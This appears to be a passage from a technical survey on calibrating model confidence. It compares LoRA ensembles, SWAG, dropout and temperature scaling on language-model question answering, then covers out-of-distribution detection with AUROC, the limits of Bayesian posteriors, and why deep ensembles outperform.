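Ensembles of DistilBERT, a small text model, hardly improved calibration in the WILDS tests. Other studies have tried the four methods on much larger language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often fine-tune such models by training them further on examples of one task. Most of the studies use multiple-choice questions, because a language model that picks an answer's letter is a classifier with a few classes.

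The model reads a question with lettered answers and gives each letter a probability of being the next token. Some probability goes to other tokens, so Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, divide by the total for the letters:

$$p_{\mathcal{T}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{T}} p(y' \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of answer letters. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.54, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06 to a, b, c and d, they sum to 0.90, and its confidence in a is 0.54/0.90 = 0.60. ECE and NLL are then computed as they are for image classification. With four options, assigning each the same probability gives an NLL of 1.39.

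### Overconfidence from small training sets

Pretrained language models are often fairly well calibrated. Wang and colleagues gave LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model with 13 billion weights, three solved examples before each question. Without fine-tuning, the model was well calibrated but often wrong. Fine-tuning made it more accurate but overconfident in its wrong answers.

A model this large can quickly learn the right answers to a few hundred training questions. Further training mainly raises its confidence, as Guo and colleagues suggested for image networks.

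Results on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, show how the amount of training data affects calibration. Its small training set has 640 questions and its medium one has 2,258, according to *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama-2-7B, another 2023 model, on both. Accuracy was 68.0% and ECE 0.308 with the small set, compared with 73.7% and 0.249 with the medium set. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 99% both times, so the extra data improved calibration by raising accuracy while confidence barely changed.

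### What low-rank adaptation changes

All the fine-tuned models above used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and trains only a small correction, called an adapter:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$. The rank $r$ is often 8, which means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

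SWAG, dropout and ensembles can all be applied to the adapters alone. Wang and colleagues report that LLaMA-13B takes 25 gigabytes and one adapter for it takes 30 megabytes, so an ensemble of five adapters adds 150 megabytes to the shared model. SWAG at rank 20 stores 22 values for each weight it samples, so it needs 660 megabytes for the adapter, compared with 550 gigabytes for the whole model.

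Despite these savings, predicting with 15 SWAG samples requires about 15 passes through all the model's layers, because each sampled adapter changes the signals inside the model.

### SWAG on Llama-2-7B

*Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Onal, Flöge and colleagues, 2024) compared SWAG with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles on Llama-2-7B. The adapters had rank 8, the ensembles had five members, and SWAG and dropout each used 15 samples. SWAG collected its snapshots at a constant learning rate, half the maximum used in ordinary fine-tuning. The tasks were OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA, and the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC, a set of science questions. Each cell gives accuracy, NLL and ECE, averaged over three training runs.

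| Method | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.9% / 0.68 / 0.091 | 76.2% / 0.69 / 0.064 | 78.3% / 0.68 / 0.083 | 57.8% / 1.14 / 0.303 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.7% / 0.68 / 0.087 | 75.8% / 0.69 / 0.066 | 77.8% / 0.68 / 0.075 | 55.4% / 1.20 / 0.078 |
| LoRA ensemble | 78.0% / 0.68 / 0.090 | 76.8% / 0.65 / 0.045 | 77.5% / 0.67 / 0.066 | 57.6% / 1.08 / 0.053 |
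| SWA | 81.2% / 1.00 / 0.149 | 77.0% / 0.89 / 0.142 | 82.7% / 1.06 / 0.142 | 63.5% / 1.87 / 0.279 |
| SWAG | 81.9% / 0.60 / 0.048 | 77.0% / 0.79 / 0.110 | 80.9% / 0.62 / 0.065 | 62.3% / 1.12 / 0.109 |
| MultiSWAG | 82.8% / 0.49 / 0.047 | 79.2% / 0.59 / 0.047 | 83.7% / 0.53 / 0.064 | 66.5% / 0.91 / 0.049 |

MultiSWAG has the lowest NLL on every task. One SWAG model is clearly better than the single network on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy but worse calibrated on CommonsenseQA. The single network's ECE of 0.303 on ARC-Challenge has a standard error of 0.194, which is too large for a useful comparison.

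Weight averaging alone raised accuracy but made NLL much worse, although it had lowered NLL on images. Perhaps the extra training at a high learning rate caused overfitting on these small datasets. Sampling from the Gaussian removed much of the added overconfidence.

To test dataset shift, Onal and colleagues took the models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and gave them questions from ARC and from the law and computer science parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

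| Method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 60.2% / 0.96 / 0.049 | 50.7% / 1.15 / 0.109 | 34.4% / 1.40 / 0.152 | 42.8% / 1.29 / 0.114 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60.1% / 0.96 / 0.050 | 50.8% / 1.15 / 0.108 | 34.4% / 1.40 / 0.151 | 42.6% / 1.29 / 0.116 |
| LoRA ensemble | 60.6% / 0.96 / 0.049 | 50.4% / 1.15 / 0.115 | 34.0% / 1.40 / 0.158 | 43.4% / 1.29 / 0.124 |
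| SWAG | 64.6% / 1.02 / 0.074 | 53.5% / 1.28 / 0.155 | 40.1% / 1.64 / 0.201 | 44.1% / 1.60 / 0.207 |
| MultiSWAG | 67.4% / 0.86 / 0.038 | 56.8% / 1.05 / 0.082 | 42.5% / 1.42 / 0.139 | 46.1% / 1.37 / 0.154 |

On all four, SWAG is more accurate than the single network but has worse NLL and ECE. MultiSWAG improves both measures on the science questions, which resemble OpenBookQA. On the law questions, no method has an NLL below 1.39, the value obtained by treating the four options as equally likely.

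The baseline in this study, a single network fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, looks weak. It got 50.7% on ARC-Challenge, while Lin and colleagues report 67.9% for the same base model and transfer. Even MultiSWAG's 56.8% is well below that. Part of SWAG's gain in accuracy may therefore come from making up for insufficient or poorly tuned training.

Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues (2025) also tested SWAG on adapters in *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence*. They used RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller text model, on four language-understanding tasks. SWAG generally had lower ECE and NLL than ordinary LoRA, but its results varied a lot between runs. It also raised the number of stored parameters from 0.8 million to 9.4 million at rank 8. Marszałek and colleagues got similar calibration with far fewer parameters by freezing $A$ and $B$, training a small square matrix between them, and fitting the SWAG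 Gaussian only to that matrix.

### Newer comparisons

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, but includes none for SWAG or temperature scaling. Its dropout and ensemble figures are identical to those of Shi and colleagues, so the two papers count as one measurement of those methods.

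The table includes two newer methods. BLoB learns a Gaussian distribution over the entries of $A$ during fine-tuning. DALorRA, the paper's own method, resembles dropout in that it randomly switches whole columns of $B$ and the matching rows of $A$ on and off, with probabilities it learns from the data. Both methods average ten samples. Each cell lists ECE and NLL, and the last three columns are for models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA.

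| Method | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Shift to ARC-Easy | Shift to chemistry | Shift to physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.164 / 1.20 | 0.098 / 0.61 | 0.108 / 0.72 | 0.325 / 1.91 | 0.384 / 2.25 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.137 / 0.99 | 0.098 / 0.62 | 0.093 / 0.61 | 0.309 / 1.91 | 0.331 / 2.02 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.135 / 0.80 | 0.082 / 0.45 | 0.072 / 0.44 | 0.189 / 1.40 | 0.268 / 1.50 |
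| BLoB | 0.059 / 0.59 | 0.034 / 0.38 | 0.051 / 0.46 | 0.148 / 1.23 | 0.123 / 1.28 |
| DALorRA | 0.056 / 0.56 | 0.031 / 0.36 | 0.038 / 0.40 | 0.146 / 1.25 | 0.155 / 1.25 |

The ensemble of three does better than the single network on both measures in every column, and dropout gives a smaller improvement. But the newer methods, which train one adapter, are better calibrated than the ensemble.

The ensemble might have done better if Shi and colleagues had averaged the members' probabilities, as is usual. They averaged the logits instead, which gives very confident members more influence. On a two-option question, if two members give an answer probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, averaging the probabilities gives 0.70, while averaging the logits gives 0.89.

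Shi and colleagues' own method adds random noise to a trained adapter, with no further training. It searches for the largest amount of noise that changes the loss on 500 training questions by no more than 0.3%. This lowered the single network's ECE to 0.116 on ARC-Challenge and 0.146 on chemistry, both below the ensemble's. On a combined set of six tasks, they also added noise to only the last layer, so that the samples could share all the earlier computation. Ten samples then took 182 seconds instead of 1,114, with almost the same ECE.

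### Temperature scaling on the same questions

Lin and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-7B includes temperature scaling, a checkpoint ensemble and Laplace-LoRA. The checkpoint ensemble averages the predictions of networks saved during one training run. Laplace-LoRA, introduced in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter's weights, based on how sharply the loss curves there. Each table cell again gives ECE and NLL.

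| Method | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Shift to ARC-Challenge | Shift to computer science | Shift to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.261 / 1.64 | 0.098 / 0.71 | 0.222 / 1.30 | 0.342 / 1.90 | 0.352 / 2.12 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.256 / 1.55 | 0.088 / 0.71 | 0.214 / 1.24 | 0.337 / 1.86 | 0.342 / 2.09 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 0.261 / 1.64 | 0.047 / 0.65 | 0.177 / 1.03 | 0.291 / 1.55 | 0.321 / 1.94 |
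| Temperature scaling | 0.046 / 0.90 | 0.072 / 0.67 | 0.094 / 0.90 | 0.164 / 1.31 | 0.227 / 1.65 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.075 / 0.86 | 0.035 / 0.62 | 0.055 / 0.85 | 0.145 / 1.26 | 0.239 / 1.68 |

Temperature scaling does far better than dropout and keeps much of its benefit under dataset shift, which it usually failed to do on corrupted images. One likely reason is that the fine-tuned model is badly overconfident even on familiar questions. The fitted temperature is therefore well above 1, which also lowers confidence on unfamiliar questions.

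Temperature scaling cannot change which answer a model picks, yet the table lists 44.4% accuracy on engineering questions with it and 41.2% without it, so the two rows must come from at least partly different networks. The margins on the scaled ECE values under shift also reach 0.06. Some of the baseline results seem to be older than the paper, since the Laplace-LoRA accuracies under shift match, to the decimal, those that Onal and colleagues had copied from the 2023 work.

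The base models in these comparisons are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of their errors is weak evidence of how large the errors of current models would be. The ranking of the methods may carry over better.

### Whether adapters that share a model gain from averaging

The DistilBERT ensembles were suspected to have failed because their members shared pretrained weights. Members of a LoRA ensemble also share these weights and differ only in their adapters. Onal and colleagues' results fit that suspicion, since an ensemble of five adapters had the same NLL as a single adapter, to two decimals, on all four shifted tests.

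Wang and colleagues instead found clear gains from ensembles. On six question sets with LLaMA-13B, ensembles of five adapters usually had better accuracy and ECE than a single adapter, while dropout with five passes improved both only marginally. Varying the order of the training data contributed more to the ensembles' gain than varying the adapters' random starting values, although either alone gave some improvement. In the Llama-3.1-8B comparison, an ensemble of three had lower ECE and NLL than one adapter on all ten tests.

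The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, and the gain could vanish when they stopped after one to three epochs or penalized predictions that differed from the pretrained model's. Adapters that have barely moved from a common starting point make similar predictions. They are also less overconfident, so averaging has less overconfidence to correct.

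Averaging also did not correct heavy overfitting. After 20 epochs of training on 411 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, Wang and colleagues' ensemble had an accuracy of 41%, an ECE of 0.40 and an NLL of 4.04, almost three times the NLL of uniform guessing. A very strong penalty on the weights in $B$ prevented this large rise in NLL, and combining the penalty with an ensemble gave the lowest NLL.

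In most of the experiments in *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), one network with LoRA was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 separately trained networks without it. Training fewer weights can thus sometimes improve calibration more than averaging an ensemble's predictions. Adding members to the LoRA ensemble mainly raised accuracy, and setting the rank too high could worsen calibration.

### Why the results say little about long answers

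Confidence is harder to define for a long answer than for a multiple-choice question, which has one right letter and a single number for the model's confidence in it. A long answer can state a legal rule correctly but get the date wrong, and the model could have phrased the same content in thousands of ways. Multiplying the token probabilities does not solve this, because a text of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each has a total probability of 0.13, even if everything in it is true.

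Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics problems and measured NLL and ECE on its written reasoning. ECE was 0.122 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.119 with dropout, 0.107 with temperature scaling and 0.071 with Laplace-LoRA. With each method, only about half the final answers were correct. The paper's table gives accuracy but no calibration error for those answers, so a user cannot judge from a low ECE on the reasoning how far to trust the final answer.

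Zhang and colleagues measured confidence more directly on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. They sampled several versions of the adapter, generated an answer with each, and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. ECE was 0.052 for DALorRA and 0.045 for BLoB. The test did not include SWAG, ordinary dropout, temperature scaling or an ensemble. Counting exact matches also works only when answers are a few words long.

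## Detecting inputs from unknown classes

A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs cannot label a bicycle correctly, but it may be less certain about the bicycle than about most cats and dogs. If so, its probabilities can be used to flag the bicycle as unfamiliar. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection or open-set recognition.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes an uncertainty score for each input and flags the input as unknown if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The simplest score is one minus the confidence. Another score, entropy, uses the probabilities of all the classes, not just the top one. Predictions of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

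Methods that average several networks can also use disagreement as a score. The usual measure is mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions:

$$\mathrm{MI}(x) = H\bigl(\bar{p}(x)\bigr) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p_m(x)\bigr)$$

Here $p_m(x)$ is the prediction of member $m$, $\bar{p}(x)$ is the average of all $M$ predictions, and $H$ is the entropy. An example with two members and two classes shows how this measure differs from entropy.

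| Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

Two ensemble members can average to 0.5 / 0.5 because both predict 0.5 / 0.5 or because each is nearly certain of a different class. Confidence and entropy cannot distinguish these cases because the averaged prediction is the same. In the first case, the members agree that the input is ambiguous, as they might for a blurred photograph of a cat. In the second, the training data did not settle how to treat such an input. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) therefore uses disagreement to detect unknown inputs, since high entropy can also come from ambiguous ones.

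A single network, with or without temperature scaling, has no members whose predictions can be compared, so detection has to rely on confidence or entropy. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot improve detection because it does not change how inputs rank by confidence. With more classes, the ranking can change. For example, if one input has probabilities of 0.69, 0.31 and almost 0, and another has 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, a temperature of 2 changes their confidences to 0.60 and 0.55, so the first now ranks higher.

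### Measuring detection with AUROC

The most common measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of unknown inputs that the detector catches against the share of known inputs that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random unknown input has a higher uncertainty score than a random known one, counting ties as half:

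$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{unknown}} > s_{\text{known}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{unknown}} = s_{\text{known}})$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose four known inputs have entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three unknown inputs have 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2. The unknown input has the higher entropy in 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 of the 12 pairs of one known and one unknown input, so the AUROC is 0.75. Flagging inputs with an entropy of at least 0.5 would detect two of the three unknown inputs and wrongly flag one of the four known ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would detect all three but wrongly flag two.

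AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated model can have a perfect AUROC. AUROC also doesn't specify a threshold, so users have to choose one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore also reports how many known inputs a detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the unknown ones.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if unknown inputs are rare. For example, a detector might catch 90% of unknown inputs and wrongly flag 10% of known ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unknown, it flags 90 of them along with 990 known inputs, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

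### The SWAG paper's test on split CIFAR-10

Maddox and colleagues trained a WideResNet on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and ran it on the full test set, half of which belonged to the other five. For each method, they made one histogram of the entropies for known classes and another for unknown ones. They then measured the difference between the histograms with a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence:

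$$D = \sum_b (p_b - q_b)\,\ln\frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

where $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the shares of known-class and unknown-class images in bin $b$. A higher value means that the histograms overlap less.

| Method | Separation score |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| Single network | 3.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.04 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.98 |
| SWAG, diagonal covariance only | 2.27 |
| SWA | 1.68 |

In the text, Maddox and colleagues name SWAG and dropout as the best methods, but the single network scored higher than dropout. In the appendix, they also write that both versions of SWAG separate the groups better than the other methods, although the diagonal version scored lower than everything except SWA. They did not test a deep ensemble.

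SWAG's lead of 0.17 over the single network is weak evidence, because the paper gives no margins of error and the score is very sensitive to nearly empty bins. Maddox and colleagues smoothed the bins with a constant of 0.0000001. If they applied it to each bin's share of the images, a bin with 75 of the 5,000 unknown-class images and no known-class images would add about 0.18 to the score. Temperature scaling's slightly lower score may also come from the binning, since scaling moves entropies into different bins even when their order hardly changes.

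The difference between SWA and SWAG is much larger. Sampling networks around the averaged weights raised the score from 1.68 to 3.31. But SWA had scored lower than the single network, and most of the increase only made up that difference.

### House numbers, newsgroups and bacteria

Ovadia and colleagues included deep ensembles in their 2019 tests of unknown classes, but they published histograms and curves rather than AUROC. In their simplest test, they trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on Not-MNIST, a set of letters. Most methods had very low entropy and high confidence on the letters. Variational inference, which had also performed best on rotated digits, had higher entropy.

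For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the unknown inputs were images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on these images, but that alone does not show that it was the best detector. A temperature above 1 also raises entropy on familiar images, and detection requires a difference in entropy between familiar and unknown images. Ensembles also had high entropy on the house numbers and were consistently accurate on the known classes.

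The text experiment used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 online discussion groups. Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on ten of the groups, and it classified 95.5% of new messages from those groups correctly. They then tested it on messages from the other ten groups and on unrelated sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark. They call the other ten groups "shifted" data, although these are also unknown classes.

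Most methods had the highest entropy on the unrelated sentences, so these were fairly easy to detect. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the ten unfamiliar newsgroups than on the familiar ones. Dropout separated known from unknown text better than the single network did. Temperature scaling hardly raised entropy on the unfamiliar newsgroups.

Ovadia and colleagues' hardest test used bacterial DNA sequences from ten known classes and 60 unknown ones. The networks correctly classified about 80% of the sequences from known classes. The researchers then mixed known and unknown sequences, counted every prediction on an unknown one as wrong, and measured accuracy among the predictions above each confidence level. The ensemble did best, followed by dropout, temperature scaling and the single network.

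Even so, the ensemble was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with confidence of at least 0.9. This accuracy depends on the proportion of unknown sequences, so it would be different in a laboratory that rarely encounters new bacteria.

### SWAG and dropout compared by AUROC

*URSABench* (Vadera, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured AUROC for SWAG, dropout and several other Bayesian methods, but not for deep ensembles. The table shows how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 detected SVHN's house numbers. Each cell gives the AUROC for entropy, then for mutual information.

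The last row is for cyclical SGLD, which adds noise to the weight updates and repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. Its 50 networks can therefore come from several regions of low loss, somewhat like the members of a deep ensemble.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.892 / – | 0.963 / – | 0.763 / – | 0.732 / – |
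| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.938 / 0.926 | 0.922 / 0.897 | 0.752 / 0.755 | 0.645 / 0.642 |
| SWAG | 0.908 / 0.878 | 0.943 / 0.914 | 0.771 / 0.732 | 0.704 / 0.672 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 0.953 / 0.952 | 0.968 / 0.966 | 0.834 / 0.820 | 0.812 / 0.818 |

With the WideResNet, the single network detected house numbers better than SWAG or dropout did. With the ResNet-50, SWAG was slightly better than the single network on both datasets, and dropout was better only on CIFAR-10. Cyclical SGLD had the highest AUROC in every column, but it took about 18 times as long to train as a single network.

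Both SWAG and dropout could probably do better than this. Vadera and colleagues used the diagonal version of SWAG, which also did poorly in the split CIFAR-10 test, and applied dropout only before the last layer. Their SWAG WideResNet classified 71.0% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 80.6% for the single network. Maddox and colleagues reached 82.4% with diagonal SWAG on the same architecture, so the settings in URSABench were probably poor.

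Mutual information was usually a worse score than entropy, despite the theoretical argument for it. This is probably because individual networks' predictions are often uncertain on unknown inputs, and mutual information subtracts this uncertainty. It also works poorly when the sampled networks are nearly identical, because it measures disagreement between them and they rarely disagree much.

URSABench's overall robustness score is less useful for judging how well a method detects unknown classes, because it averages the SVHN results with results for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. A network therefore loses points for correctly classifying an STL-10 airplane with high confidence. The ImageNet part of the benchmark has the same problem, since the inputs it treats as unknown are sketches of ImageNet's own classes.

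In the 2025 comparison by Jordahn and colleagues, described earlier, ensembles of Bayesian models had a slight advantage over plain ensembles on unfamiliar datasets.

### Detectors built for the purpose

Many methods only detect unknown inputs and do not try to improve the predicted probabilities. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collects over 30 methods from this and related fields in one benchmark. The 2023 version, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 40 methods and includes full-size ImageNet.

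That version separates "near" unknown classes from "far" ones. For CIFAR-10, the near classes are other everyday objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far classes include digits and textures. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets into these groups by how difficult they were for detectors in practice. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

The table gives AUROC for near classes, then for far classes. KNN measures how close an input's internal features are to those of training images. ASH discards most of the signals in a late layer before computing its score. Outlier Exposure trains the network on images from outside the known classes, so it learns to give uncertain predictions for them.

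| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network's confidence | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 0.881 / 0.910 | 0.837 / 0.908 | 0.771 / 0.876 |
| KNN | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.848 / 0.890 | – |

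Temperature scaling raised AUROC slightly everywhere, by at most 0.024. ASH raised AUROC for far classes on ImageNet from 0.852 to 0.957, but on CIFAR-10 it was much worse than plain confidence. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every dataset. Near classes remained difficult to detect on ImageNet, where ASH improved on confidence by only 0.022 and KNN did worse than confidence.

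The comparison somewhat favors the purpose-built detectors because Zhang and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on a separate set of unknown-class images, which a user may not have. The main results also leave out Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, so they do not show whether KNN or ASH would beat an ensemble. The rows labeled "MCD" and "MDSEns" in the original table are other methods.

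A detector may also have to treat damaged images of known classes as known. One that relies on low confidence may flag a blurred image of a dog as unknown, even when dogs are a known class. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding corrupted and restyled images to the known group, and all the methods had serious difficulty.

Good calibration under corruption makes unknown classes harder to detect, because confidence must also fall on corrupted images. In the 2026 repeat of the CIFAR-10 corruption test, ensemble members also disagreed far more on corrupted images than on clean ones, although every image belonged to a known class. A user therefore cannot tell from high disagreement whether an image is corrupted or belongs to an unknown class.

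Training can help, however. Augmenting the training data with AugMix raised the AUROC for near classes on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822 with ASH and from 0.760 to 0.775 with plain confidence.

### Why an exact posterior can be certain far from the data

Using Bayesian methods to detect unknown classes relies on the assumption that many different networks fit the training data, and that they agree near the data but disagree elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning point out that Bayes' theorem does not guarantee this disagreement. They imagine a model with two possible functions, which differ at every input. Once the training data identify the correct one, no uncertainty about the function remains, even at inputs unlike any in the training data.

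For example, suppose that function $g$ gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 at every input, that $h$ gives it 0.1, and that both are equally plausible at first. After ten training examples, nine of them from class 1, the odds in favor of $g$ are

$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.1^9 \times 0.9} = 9^8 \approx 43 \text{ million to } 1$$

The posterior is exactly right, given the assumptions, but almost every network sampled from it would be $g$, so the samples would agree with each other as much on an image of a bicycle as on an image of a cat.

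Real networks can represent far more than two functions, so D'Angelo and Henning also studied very wide ones. With suitable priors, an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process, for which they could compute the posterior of a regression problem exactly. The uncertainty about the function at a new input $x_*$ has the form

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i)$$

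The kernel $k$ describes how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related before training, the $x_i$ are the training inputs, and the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the data and the new input. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the sum is how much the data reduce it.

With the RBF kernel, a common choice, the first term is the same everywhere and $k$ shrinks quickly with distance, so uncertainty is low only near training inputs, as detection requires. With a single noise-free training point, a starting variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, the variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and almost 1 at a distance of 3.

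Ordinary networks with ReLU units, which set negative signals to zero, have a different kernel. Their uncertainty before training varies across inputs, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear link between the kernel and distance, so low uncertainty need not mean that an input is close to the data. They saw similar patterns in networks of ordinary width when they sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On pairs of handwritten digits, the most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing.

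A prior that improves predictions can make detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel cut the average squared test error from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty also stayed low outside the range of the training data, because it extends the repeating pattern there.

They name the SWAG paper among several whose detection tests give the false impression that the true posterior must be good at detecting unknown classes. SWAG might therefore miss unknown classes even if it matched the posterior perfectly. Deep ensembles are not guaranteed to detect them either, because ordinary training does not require their members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. But most of the demonstrations use small regression problems, so they do not show how often detection fails on photographs.

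By the same argument, no test on a few chosen datasets can prove that a model detects unknown inputs in general, because these inputs include everything outside the training classes. D'Angelo and Henning suggest also generating inputs about which the model is certain and checking whether they resemble the training data.

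## Explaining why deep ensembles usually do better

In most comparisons so far, deep ensembles gave the best probabilities under dataset shift. The usual explanation is that separately trained networks make different mistakes, which partly cancel when their predictions are averaged, while networks sampled around one solution make mostly the same mistakes. Critics reply that one larger network would do just as well. Another explanation is that ensembles come closer to the Bayesian posterior.

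### What averaging guarantees

Suppose member $m$ of an ensemble gives the true class a probability of $p_m$. Then

$$-\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl(-\ln p_m\bigr)$$

The left side is the ensemble's loss, and the right side is the average loss of its members. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies because $-\ln p$ is convex. On any example, the ensemble's NLL is therefore never above its members' average, and it is lower exactly when the members give the true class different probabilities.

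In an earlier example, three networks gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 that a tissue slide showed a tumor. If the slide does show one, the networks' average loss is 0.41 and the ensemble's loss is 0.36. If the tissue is healthy, the losses are 1.47 and 1.20. Averaging the predictions reduces the loss much more in the second case, where two of the three networks are confidently wrong.

Despite this guarantee, the best member can still beat the ensemble, as the first network does with a loss of 0.11 on a tumor slide. The guarantee also doesn't cover ECE, which averaging can raise if the members are already well calibrated.

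*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that an ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average score by the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. In the slide example, this difference is 0.093 whichever class is correct.

The possible saving depends on how similar the members' errors are. Let a member's error on an input be the probability it gives a class minus the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose that the errors of all $M$ members have the same variance across inputs, and that any two members' errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the averaged error adds up $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances and divides by $M^2$, so

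$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{one member})} = \frac{M + M(M-1)\,r}{M^2} = r + \frac{1-r}{M}$$

| Correlation | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Averaging two members whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 works better than averaging a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. Ashukha and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR, where a hundred SWAG samples performed only as well as two to six separately trained networks.

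The formula also shows why each added member helps less than the one before. Whatever the correlation, two members give half of the possible improvement, five give 80% and ten give 90%. In the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, the first five or so members likewise gave most of the improvement.

### Disagreement between separate training runs

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether separate training runs have less correlated errors than samples taken around one trained network. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and also used larger tasks, including ImageNet. They sampled in four ways: dropout, random directions in weight space, a Gaussian with a separate variance for each weight, and a low-rank Gaussian. The two Gaussians resemble parts of SWAG.

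They measured disagreement as the share of test images to which two networks assign different labels, divided by the error rate of the sampled network. They divided by the error rate because a less accurate network can disagree on more images. Suppose the first network has 90% accuracy on ten classes and the sampled network has 85%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 23% of the images, which gives a score of 1.56. If the sampled network's predictions are the first's with some labels changed at random, they disagree on 5.6%, which gives a score of 0.38.

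Samples drawn around one solution offered a worse trade-off between accuracy and disagreement than independent runs did. The difference was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. Even the independent runs disagreed less than they would have if their errors had been fully independent.

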